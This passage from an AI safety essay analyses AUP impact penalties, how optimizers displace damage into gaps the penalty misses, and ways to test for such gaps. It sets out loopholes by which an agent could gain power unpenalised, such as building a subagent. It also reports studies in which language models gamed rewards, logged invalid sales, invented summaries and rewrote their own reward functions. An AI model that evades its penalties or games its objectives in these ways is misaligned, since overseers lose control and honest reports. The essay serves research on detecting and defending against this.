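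Turner and colleagues list navigation, one of the benchmark's three tasks, among those they had not tried, though it would have been especially informative about AUP. The agent has to reach an exit through moving patterns, some yellow and robust, others green and fragile. Both kinds react similarly at first, so the agent has to distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones, which attainable utility should help it do well. Wainwright and Eckersley found that even a weak penalty on changed cells cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

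### Results from 2019 and 2020

These experiments are now six and seven years old, and the agents were small. The SafeLife policy network had three hidden layers, and no experiment needed more than 3 GB of GPU memory. Wainwright and Eckersley attributed part of the damage done by their PPO agents to mistakes. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes, so AUP would have less accidental damage to prevent, and more of the remaining damage would be the kind that earns the agent reward.

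In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a programmer with the username udeepam later adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The published code includes instructions for training the auxiliary Q-function and the AUP agent, but no results. Procgen would be a useful second test because its games don't share SafeLife's rules, though a researcher would first have to define a side effect score for each game.

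## How an optimizer moves its damage to where the penalty does not look

Suppose an auxiliary set contains a single reward that depends on nearby patterns but not on distant ones. Each nearby unit that the agent changes adds 0.6 to the penalty, and each distant unit adds nothing. The agent has two plans. The careful plan earns a primary reward of 8 and changes 1 nearby unit, while the careless plan earns 10 and changes 6. At λ = 1 the careful plan scores 7.4 and the careless one 6.4, so the penalty leads the agent to choose the careful plan. The same is true for any λ between about 0.67 and 13.3. Above that range, the agent does best by doing nothing.

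The agent then finds a third plan that also earns 10 but changes 6 distant units. This plan has a penalty of 0, so it scores 10 at every λ and is the best choice whenever λ is above zero. The agent now damages six units instead of one, but its penalty falls from 0.6 to 0. A designer who monitored only the penalty would conclude that the agent had become safer.

The distant plan doesn't even have to be good at the task. Suppose it earns only 7.5, less than either of the others.

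| λ | Careless plan | Careful plan | Distant plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 | careless |
| 0.75 | 7.3 | 7.55 | 7.5 | careful |
| 1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 | distant |
| 5 | −8 | 5 | 7.5 | distant |

Without a penalty, the agent would never choose the distant plan. Once λ passes about 0.83, it gives up half a point of primary reward to avoid the penalty for damaging one nearby unit, and damages six distant units instead. A designer who raised λ from 0.75 to 1 for extra safety would cause this switch. The solvent spill in the factory followed the same pattern, since without a penalty, the robot would have wrecked the press and left the drain alone.

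### When a large enough λ is enough

Raising λ can rule out every harmful action only if each of them carries some penalty. Let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action, and let B be the most that any harmful action gains in primary reward over doing nothing. Doing nothing has no penalty, so a harmful action's advantage over it is at most

$$B - \lambda\kappa$$

This is negative whenever λ is above B/κ, and the agent then prefers doing nothing to every harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove the same condition for a related method. If κ is 0, some harmful action has no penalty, and if that action gains anything over doing nothing, no λ makes the agent prefer doing nothing.

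The condition guarantees safety but not usefulness. A harmless action that gains g and has a penalty of p beats doing nothing only if λ is below g/p. In the opening example, before the distant plan appears, B is 10 and κ is 3.6, so any λ above 2.8 is certain to exclude the careless plan, and the careful plan still beats doing nothing for any λ below 13.3. For the death in a crowd of 500 described earlier, κ is about 0.07. If causing it gained the agent 10, λ would have to exceed 143. A harmless step with a penalty of 1 would then have to gain more than 143 in primary reward to be worth taking, so in practice the agent would do nothing.

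Both κ and B depend on what the agent can do. Each new harmful plan it discovers can lower κ or raise B, and no discovery can do the reverse. A λ that was safe for a weak agent can therefore fail for a stronger one, even with the same auxiliary set.

Errors in the Q-function make this worse, because an agent that trains against a fixed network tends to settle on actions whose penalty the network underestimates. Suppose the agent knows ten careless plans, each earning 10 with a true penalty of 3.6, and the network's errors on their penalties are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 2.1. At λ = 1, a plan with that estimate scores 7.9 and beats the careful plan's 7.4. With a thousand careless plans, the lowest estimate averages about 0.4. As with the auxiliary weights, this happens because the agent chooses its plan after the errors are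 fixed.

### What happens to attributes that an objective omits

In the opening example, distant damage benefits the agent by assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which damaging whatever an objective omits always eventually helps the agent score higher on that objective.

Their model describes the world by L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the robot a *proxy*, an objective that increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The robot then improves the proxy until it is as close as it can get to the best feasible value.

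"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This might be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. The robot will eventually push people's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a *compact* set, which roughly means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition, because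 people then gain less from each further unit of resources spent on an attribute as the amount of that attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes' values can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each to 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it by raising both to 7.1 and letting the others fall to 0, for a total utility of 14.1. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, people end up worse off than at the start.

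An impact penalty is one way to stop this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly constant, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They add that this is hard to do when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. AUP can't do it, because it discourages only the changes that its auxiliary rewards register.

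If a penalty fixes some omitted attributes and leaves the rest free, the paper's short proof still works for the free ones, though the paper doesn't analyze this case. Lowering a free attribute still releases resources, so if the world settles into a steady state, every free attribute ends at its minimum.

Suppose the recommender starts with all four attributes at 5, and a penalty keeps diversity there but doesn't register well-being. Revenue and engagement then rise to 6.1 each, and well-being falls to 0. Total utility is 17.2, which is better than 14.1, but the penalty has not protected well-being.

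The penalty can even make people worse off partway through the optimization. When revenue and engagement reach 6 each, they use 72 of the 100 units of resources. Without a penalty, the other 28 units keep diversity and well-being at 3.7 each, if the system cuts both equally. If the penalty holds diversity at 5, only 3 units remain for well-being, which falls to 1.7. Total utility is then 18.7 with the penalty and 19.5 without it. The penalty has moved the damage from diversity to well-being, and because of diminishing returns, concentrating the loss on one attribute lowers total utility more than spreading it over two.

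These theorems assume that all attributes compete for the same resources, which isn't always true. A green pattern in a far corner of a SafeLife board takes nothing from the blue squares where the agent builds, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it. The theorems apply to damage that frees something the agent can use, such as time, space, energy or money. They also assume that the agent keeps optimizing without limit, whereas a real training run stops.

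### Recent theory on misspecified objectives

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an older result from economics, that workers neglect the parts of a job their employer can't measure. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The evaluation drives part of the agent's behavior, and what the designer wants drives the rest. Wang and Huang prove that the uncovered dimensions get less effort than they should, or at best the right amount.

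For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight, and each dimension's quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation drives half of the agent's behavior, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and 20% into the other, although an even split would be best.

They also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. If each tool adds one dimension of quality and each pair of tools adds another, ten tools produce 55 dimensions and a hundred produce 5,050. A designer who adds five checks per tool covers 91% of the dimensions with ten tools but only 10% with a hundred. These figures assume that every pair interacts, and a single auxiliary reward may register many kinds of damage. Still, a designer should expect more gaps when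 an agent gets new abilities, even if its objective stays the same.

Even a very narrow gap can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large positive reward before starting again. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns about 0.19 per step.

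Suppose the designer rewards the stepping stone with 1 instead of −1, because people value it for what it leads to. An agent that stays there forever earns 1 per step on the mistaken reward, compared with about 0.21 for completing cycles, so it never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. The designer's single mistake was small compared with the reward for the goal. An auxiliary set that fails to register one profitable kind of damage could have a similar effect if the agent can repeat that damage indefinitely.

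The same three researchers later asked how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe for a highly capable agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), they call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set between the results of random behavior and the much worse results of skillfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least

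$$\frac{D}{p}$$

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D increases with the gap between the safety threshold and what pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least four million bits.

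Random auxiliary rewards supply none. This doesn't prove that AUP fails. The theorem assumes that the objective scores outcomes and that the designer sets it without knowing anything about the environment beyond what people's preferences imply. But AUP computes its penalty from how the environment works, and its protection comes from that. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others, which is rarely true in practice.

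In their other main result, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent kept close to a default way of behaving can do better than the default even if its objective contains very little information about what people want. When the default is safe, keeping the agent close to it reduces both the damage that the auxiliary rewards register and the damage that they don't. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes the agent less useful.

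### Gaining power while attainable utility stays the same

An auxiliary reward for distant patterns would solve the problem in the opening example. But in 2020, Turner and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described ways around the penalty that can work even when an auxiliary reward depends on the right thing. These workarounds exploit the definition of attainable utility, which is what the agent could collect if it started pursuing the auxiliary reward. The agent never has to pursue that reward, so if it can arrange for something to hold it back only if it tries, its attainable utility stays low while its real influence grows.

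Turner's example uses an auxiliary reward that pays a point for every step the agent is switched on. This reward usually tracks power, because an agent with more power over its surroundings can usually keep itself running for longer. A very capable agent could get around this by building a machine that watches its behavior and, if the agent ever started maximizing its survival, limits it to the total reward it could have collected before. The agent could then gain a great deal of power to pursue its primary reward without changing its attainable utility for survival. Turner calls such cases *auxiliary loopholes* and argues that designers should expect them when they select strongly for plans that achieve a goal without raising a particular measure of power.

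Armstrong argues that the agent can build a second agent and let it do the work. His forum post *Appendix* illustrates this with a gridworld where a robot earns its primary reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that would let the robot teleport anywhere. The designer doesn't want it to become that powerful, so the one auxiliary reward is given for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

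Suppose the red button is worth 100, γ is 0.9 and the robot is two moves from the nearest device. It needs a third move to teleport, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. Moving one step closer would raise this to 81, a change of 8.1. If λ is large enough, the penalty works as intended here, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the devices.

Then the robot finds spare parts beside it and does the following:

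1. It builds a second robot without going any nearer to a device. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to a device and teleport, so its attainable utility stays at 72.9.
2. It programs the second robot to stay idle for its first two turns, so that the new robot can't help or hinder it on that route.
3. It then does nothing forever, which by definition has no penalty, while the second robot walks to a device, teleports and presses the blue button.

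The penalty measures only what the first robot could do. Including the second robot's abilities wouldn't be simple, because the designer would have to define in advance what counts as an agent. Armstrong compares a second robot with a fixed program to a rolling boulder. Neither can do anything except follow its course, so it isn't clear what it would mean to say that either could achieve something else. He later argued, without using a second robot, that an agent that can restrict its own future actions can keep its attainable utility from rising and still do what it wanted. Turner said he basically agreed.

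The baseline affects how much protection remains. In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong considers a penalty that compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. With that baseline, a second agent lets the first become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but doesn't let it become weaker. Both AUP and relative reachability have this loophole, but he concludes that it mostly defeats AUP, which was meant to limit an agent's power, and not relative reachability, which was meant to preserve the agent's access to states. SafeLife's one-step comparison is easier to evade, because an agent that has built its helper can avoid all further penalties by standing still.

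Such a plan would take considerable skill. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong said the question is whether the first agent is clever enough to build a second agent that escapes the penalty. He didn't claim that second agents would escape it in general. A reader objected that building a machine able to weaken its maker should itself cause a large penalty unless the effect is reversible. A large auxiliary set also makes the plan harder, since the agent has to keep many values constant at once. Turner called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. He proposed measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own primary reward instead, which removes the auxiliary loopholes but still lets the agent avoid the penalty through a second agent. He still expected a better design to solve the problem, because earlier objections to AUP had proved fixable.

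### Do trained agents find and use the gaps?

No SafeLife result shows an agent deliberately exploiting its penalty. The closest case involved a penalty on changed cells, rather than AUP, that led agents to wipe out yellow patterns. But the published AUP scores cover only green cells, so they could hardly have revealed damage moved elsewhere.

An agent may also never find the gap in the penalty. If one plan in 10,000 exploits it, an agent that tries 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one. SafeLife agents learned by making small adjustments to what they were already doing, so they were unlikely to discover a plan that earns reward only after many unusual steps, such as building a helper.

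Turner later raised a deeper objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, and that the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward when it can't both get reward and finish the task, and he doubts that training usually produces such an agent. A note added in 2023 limits the claim to methods such as PPO, the algorithm used in SafeLife, and excludes agents that choose each action by searching for the highest predicted reward.

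This objection weakens the argument about Armstrong's robot more than the one about displaced damage. The robot has to foresee the penalty and plan around it, and an agent that doesn't pursue reward as a goal has much less reason to do that. But an agent can learn to displace damage without pursuing reward. If it happens to try the distant plan, it receives 10 instead of 7.4, and training makes it more likely to use that plan again. Turner accepts that trained models often find unintended solutions that earn reward, and he treats this as separate from wanting reward.

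Experiments with language models support the second kind of worry. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small levels from 2017. Several levels have both a reward the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the same models scored close to the minimum, with no such gap between observed reward and hidden score.

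The models found the exploit almost immediately and settled on it before trying anything better, so Çağatan and Zhao don't attribute this to a deliberate search for loopholes. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A gap on the most obvious route to the reward is therefore dangerous even if the agent would never look for it. One limitation is that Çağatan and Zhao trained no models on Sokoban, the level about side effects. They only tested four larger models there, whose observed rewards exceeded their hidden scores by 6 to 10 points, where the maximum is about 45.

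Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to take unintended actions that score well. In one of their eight tests, a model that is short of its sales quota can log invalid sales. In another, it can invent a summary of an article that is missing from its files. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited the tests more often after the training, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others.

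Part of this increase comes from ability, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to cheat. Giving a trained model more time to reason had only a weak effect, and every model cheated less in at least one test when it reasoned for longer. The size of the training effect depends heavily on the test. In this study, DeepSeek's R1 exploited the tests 56% more often than V3, the model it was trained from. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a different benchmark, on which V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, another model trained from V3, cheated 13.9% of the time, or about 23 times as often.

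There is also evidence that more capable models exploit gaps less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then used hidden tests to check whether their programs met the specification. Stronger models had smaller differences between their visible and hidden scores, although the difference never disappeared. They were better at working out what the specification implied. This is reassuring for an agent whose written instructions cover what it should leave alone. It is less reassuring for side effects, which are a problem because nobody wrote them down, and it provides little evidence about agents like those in SafeLife, which receive no instructions.

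The difficulty of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat available in each. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. An impact penalty makes a task harder to do honestly, because the agent has to find a plan that earns reward without causing damage that the penalty registers. If the pattern carries over, a heavier penalty could make an agent more likely to exploit a gap in what the penalty registers, as happened with the distant plan once λ passed 0.83.

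None of these experiments included an impact penalty, so they apply to AUP only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for simple displacement, because AUP's reward is also a score that omits things people care about. A capable agent trained heavily on such a score will probably exploit any omission that makes its task easier.

The evidence for elaborate workarounds is much thinner. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. Of the behaviors in these studies, this comes closest to an agent defeating its own measure. It happened less than 1% of the time, and such a training sequence may not arise naturally, according to the review.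 But further training against the behavior didn't eliminate it, and even at a rate of 0.1%, an agent that carried out 10,000 tasks would do it about ten times.

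## Testing an auxiliary set for gaps before relying on it

A designer with a simulator can look for coverage gaps before deploying an agent. The search has five steps. Researchers have already tried some of them in some form, and the others are new proposals that follow from how the penalty works.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause each kind of damage in simulation | Published, but as a test of agents rather than of penalties |
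| 2. Compare its penalty with that of ordinary movement | New proposal |
| 3. Score the trained agent on a fresh random set | Published for ordinary rewards, new for impact penalties |
| 4. Train for longer and with stronger optimizers | Longer training published for SafeLife, the rest new |
| 5. Search for large changes with a small penalty | Published for language models, new for AUP |

### Cause the damage on purpose

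The designer first lists the changes that would matter, such as a wrecked press, a blocked exit or a polluted drain. The list can start with the kinds of damage that small sets tend to miss. The five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019 are effectively a short list of this kind, and researchers have since collected more than a dozen test cases for impact measures. In one test case, a robot has almost finished a nuclear power plant but still has to add the safety features, so doing nothing would be a disaster.

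These tests check what an agent does, and an agent may avoid damage for reasons unrelated to its auxiliary set. Measuring the penalty directly is more informative, and it requires only the auxiliary Q-functions. The designer can measure it in two ways:

- script the agent through the harmful actions and add up the penalties;
- edit the simulated world so that the damage has already happened, and compare attainable utility before and after.

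If the edit changes attainable utility a lot but the scripted actions add little penalty, the auxiliary rewards depend on the damage and the problem is the comparison with the no-op, as it was with the solvent tap. If both numbers are small, either the set has a coverage gap or the network's estimates are wrong. To find out which, the designer can train the auxiliary policy further in the damaged world and measure how much reward it actually collects. If it collects much less than before the damage, the network's estimates were wrong and better training should help.

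### The registration ratio

A raw penalty means little by itself, because its size depends on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The designer can divide it by the penalty for harmless activity:

$$\text{registration ratio} = \frac{\text{average penalty for the change}}{\text{average penalty for ordinary movement}}$$

If the damage takes several steps, the fair comparison is with the same number of ordinary steps from the same starting place. A ratio near 1 between the damage penalty and the ordinary penalty indicates a gap. In the factory, wrecking the press had a penalty of 5.45 and walking had 0.45, a ratio of about 12. The solvent spill had a ratio of 1, which rose to 12 once the set included a reward for a clean drain.

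The 2019 formula offers a precedent. Turner and colleagues let the designer scale the penalty by the penalty for "some mild action", and proved that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same positive number then leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. The registration ratio has the same property, so a designer can use it to compare sets with very different raw penalties.

Suppose a designer draws ten random auxiliary sets and measures four effects under each set. If ordinary movement has an average penalty of 0.4, the effects might score as follows, using invented numbers.

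| Effect | Average penalty | Registration ratio | Lowest ratio in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck the only press | 6.0 | 15 | 9 |
| Shut a worker in behind a crate | 2.0 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Push a crate that the robot can pull back | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pour solvent into the drain | 0.42 | 1.05 | 1.0 |

Every draw of the auxiliary set misses the solvent, while only some miss the trapped worker. Moving the crate is harmless but has a higher ratio than the solvent, so the ratio indicates whether the penalty registers a change, not how harmful the change is.

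Errors in the Q-function pull ratios toward 1. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the action that shifted every auxiliary value by 0.5 would have a ratio of only about 1.1.

### How large the ratio has to be

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test environment that helps answer this. The agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted designers to show that some agent takes the first option, rather than switching between the other two depending on λ. Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of jump.

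Suppose the mild plan earns 0.8 with a total penalty of 1, and the power grab earns 1 with a penalty of 5. The agent then chooses the mild plan for any λ between 0.05 and 0.8. If the auxiliary set barely registers the power grab, so that its penalty is only 1.2, the agent never chooses the mild plan. It chooses the power grab when λ is below about 0.83 and does nothing when λ is higher.

In general, when doing nothing earns nothing, the mild plan wins at some λ exactly when

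$$\frac{\text{penalty of the harmful plan}}{\text{penalty of the mild plan}} > \frac{\text{reward of the harmful plan}}{\text{reward of the mild plan}}$$

If the mild plan is ordinary movement of the same length, the left side is the registration ratio, which must therefore exceed the factor by which doing the damage raises the agent's reward. A ratio of 1.1 is enough to deter damage that saves the robot a little time, but not damage that doubles its output. Even if the set passes this test, the designer still has to find a λ that works for all kinds of damage at once.

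In their 2019 gridworld study, Turner and colleagues similarly reported how often the agent completed the task and how often it caused the side effect in each setting, so readers can see whether a safe agent was also useful. Krakovna's environment would add an incentive to gain power. A harmful plan that gains no power would also be worth adding, because Krakovna pointed out that an AI designing viruses in a laboratory could accidentally cause a pandemic without becoming more powerful.

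### Score the finished agent on a fresh set

A trained agent may have a low penalty because it does little damage, or because it has learned to do damage that its auxiliary set misses. To tell these apart, the designer can draw two random sets, train the agent against the first and use the second only for scoring. To put the two penalties on the same scale, the designer divides each by the penalty that its set gives for ordinary movement. If the second set's penalty rises during training while the first set's stays flat, the agent has learned to do damage that the first set misses.

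In the earlier example with nearby and distant units, switching from the careful plan to the distant one lowered the penalty from 0.6 to 0. A fresh reward that responded to distant units as strongly as the original responded to nearby ones would have gone from 0 to 3.6.

A reviewer of the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues asked whether the penalty could also measure how well an agent avoids side effects. It can't do so for an agent that trained against that penalty, as this example illustrates. A fresh auxiliary set is a better measure because the agent has had no chance to adapt to it.

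Researchers have run similar tests on ordinary rewards. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli scored AUP agents on 1,000 unseen rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents on flawed rewards for tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy. They then sampled 1,000 alternative weightings of the true reward's features at each of several levels of correlation with the flawed reward, and reported the mean and variance of the agents' scores. Neither study used a second random set to check an impact penalty.

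The fresh set must not influence any design decision. Wainwright and Eckersley likewise rule out training agents on SafeLife's side effect score, because the agents would overfit to the test. A designer who redraws the training set until the fresh score looks good has fitted the training set to the fresh set, and needs another fresh set for an independent test.

A fresh set also can't reveal a gap that it shares with the old one. A second reward from the same one-dimensional SafeLife encoder, for example, would add nothing. Training a new encoder helps, but if its input pictures also lack color, it will miss the same color changes. The fresh set should therefore differ in construction, for example by using color pictures, a wider view or a higher discount factor.

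*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures cheating by coding agents, contains a close parallel. It checks agents' programs against both visible and held-out tests, since a cheating program should pass only the visible ones. In three cases, an agent used a shortcut that passed both sets because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. These were the only such cases on unambiguous problems, so held-out tests usually worked, but they failed where both sets had the same weakness.

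### Warning signs during training

Some recent methods look for over-optimization during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six automatic detectors. One tracks the correlation between the reward the agent trains on and the true objective, and raises an alarm if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. On 2,156 expert-labeled episodes, the framework detected 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 episodes with reward hacking, it would miss about 18 and raise about 23 false alarms.

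The correlation alarm needs a measure of the true objective, which an AUP designer usually lacks. In a simulator, the designer could use the fresh-set score instead and watch for the two penalties to diverge, though nobody has tested how well this works.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for signs of over-optimization inside the policy network. In its example, a learned reward gave high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed. The model's internal activity differed clearly between over-optimized and normal answers. A signal like this doesn't require the true objective, but the comparison shows only eight answers of each kind. It is also unclear whether the small networks used in SafeLife would show anything similar.

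### Train for longer and with stronger optimizers

The same NeurIPS reviewer asked whether an agent that kept training could "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. Turner and colleagues replied that it did not, based on their 15-million-step runs. But side effects rose on append-spawn, and a fresh-set score would have helped tell whether that was chance or early overfitting.

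A test that stops too early can miss a gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization of a flawed reward gets stronger. If the true reward first rises and then falls, a designer who stops before the turning point sees only improvement. The proof covers optimization controlled by a single number, and a SafeLife training run may not meet its conditions.

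*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when a language model will start cheating during training, defined as the first training step at which at least half of its sampled attempts cheat. It sorts possible behaviors into categories and uses a few reference runs to learn how training strengthens or weakens each category. An AUP designer could use a similar forecast to decide how long to run a test, but only for exploits that already have a category.

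Longer training with the same algorithm is also a limited test, because different optimizers exploit different errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this with exact calculations for a choice among five outputs. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. In one version, the flawed reward overrates poor outputs that are rare at first:

- Adjusting the probabilities freely raises the true reward to 0.67, after which it falls to 0.40.
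- Selecting outputs by their score raises it to 0.68, after which it falls toward 0.10.
- A more restricted optimizer, which can shift the probabilities only along one feature, ends at 0.60.

The restricted optimizer looks safe here, but it brings the true reward down to 0.04 when the largest error is on an output that was already common. A designer who tested it on only one of these flawed rewards could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

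For AUP, a stronger test could use a larger network, a different learning algorithm or an agent that plans ahead with the simulator. The designer should also repeat the test at higher values of λ, since an agent gains more by evading a heavier penalty.

### Search for large changes with a small penalty

Ordinary training finds only the gaps that help with the task at hand. A designer can look for others by training a separate agent to maximize

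$$\text{change to the world} - \mu \times \text{AUP penalty}$$

where μ sets how strongly the search avoids the penalty. In SafeLife, the change could be the side effect formula applied to every type of cell, not just green ones. The designer raises μ until the agent's penalty is no higher than that of ordinary movement, then examines what it still manages to change. Some of those changes will be harmless, so a person has to judge them. Others may exploit errors in the Q-function, which the retraining check from the first step can identify.

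*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable search on language models. One model, the "Hacker", searches for flaws in a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. AUP's auxiliary network is also frozen, so a similar setup should be possible. Beigi and colleagues found that a Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it was not rewarded for sycophancy. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that a search can help against exploits it did not find.

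The designer can also search over rewards instead of policies. Liu and colleagues take a trained agent and look for the weights on a list of known features that define the reward under which its behavior scores worst, considering only rewards with an assumed correlation to the one it trained on. Large weights point to features the agent may be exploiting. But their agent trained with a known feature list lost some of its advantage when they scored it on features missing from that list.

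Liu and colleagues also measured how much time each agent spent in situations that a reference agent had never entered. A similar warning sign for AUP would be time spent on boards unlike those the auxiliary network trained on, where the network's estimates are least reliable.

Another proposal is to offer the agent a honeypot, a very large reward for something that a working penalty would prevent, such as blowing up the moon. The agent maximizes reward over only the next few steps, so it gains nothing by waiting for a better plan. If ordinary rewards go up to 1 and the honeypot reward is 1,000, an agent that has found a way around the penalty will try any plan with more than a one in 1,000 chance of success, and its first attempt will probably be clumsy and easy to stop. A commenter objected that this test shows only how a short-sighted agent behaves, and that the agent might fake evidence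 of the explosion instead of causing it.

### Report the worst case

An average can hide a gap. Suppose one agent leaves 95 of 100 levels untouched and destroys every green pattern on the other five. Its average damage is 5%, so it looks safer than an agent that disturbs 10% of the patterns on every level. Wainwright and Eckersley published histograms for their 100 benchmark levels, which show such differences. Turner and colleagues averaged their main SafeLife results over seeds and sets of levels, but plotted the separate runs in an appendix.

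Averaging over random auxiliary sets is also misleading because the designer will deploy only one set. The trapped worker in the table above has an average registration ratio of 5, but the ratio is 1.1 under the worst of the ten sets. If one set in 20 has a gap like this, five draws will miss it 77% of the time, and 18 draws, the number of AUP runs per SafeLife task, will miss it 40% of the time. The designer would need 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

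The designer should report the lowest ratio for each kind of damage, along with the number of draws and starting places. The lowest of many noisy measurements will be low partly by chance, so it makes sense to repeat the worst cases before calling them gaps. The set the designer deploys needs its own test, whatever the other draws showed.

### Gaps that no test will find

These steps reveal a gap only if someone thought to simulate the damage or a search happened to find it. If the simulated factory has no drain, every test will miss the solvent. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, and adding deliberately extreme inputs. This reduces the problem, but the designer still has to decide what goes into each environment.

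A search that finds no gap is also limited evidence that the deployed agent will find none. If 300 independent searches find no gap, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such searches would find one. But that bound applies only to further runs of the same search, and a more capable deployed agent may find gaps that the searches could not. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty."

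## Ways to widen what the penalty registers

If a test shows that the factory's auxiliary set misses the drain, the designer can add a reward for a clean drain, but this fixes only that gap. Protecting things that nobody thought to test requires a more general change to the penalty. Researchers have proposed several. Each closes only some gaps, and most also raise the penalty on harmless actions.

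### More random rewards from different encoders

Drawing more random rewards fixes gaps that come from an unlucky draw. In the invented test results of the previous section, one of the ten sets barely registered the worker shut in behind a crate, though the average ratio was 5. Pooling all ten into a single set would give a ratio of about 5. But the ratio for the solvent would stay near 1, because none of the ten sets registered it.

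With learned encoders, the extra rewards must also depend on different features. They could be eight weighted sums of a 16-dimensional encoder's outputs, or they could come from eight separate encoders, provided their training pictures differ, as they should for a fresh test set. One of these encoders could train on pictures collected by a skilled agent.

The main drawback of using more auxiliary rewards is the extra training. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained a separate Q-network for a million steps for each auxiliary reward. Eight rewards would therefore take eight million steps, more than the entire five-million-step run with one. In their SafeLife sweep, they never combined several rewards with several latent dimensions, so nobody knows how well using more rewards would work with learned encoders.

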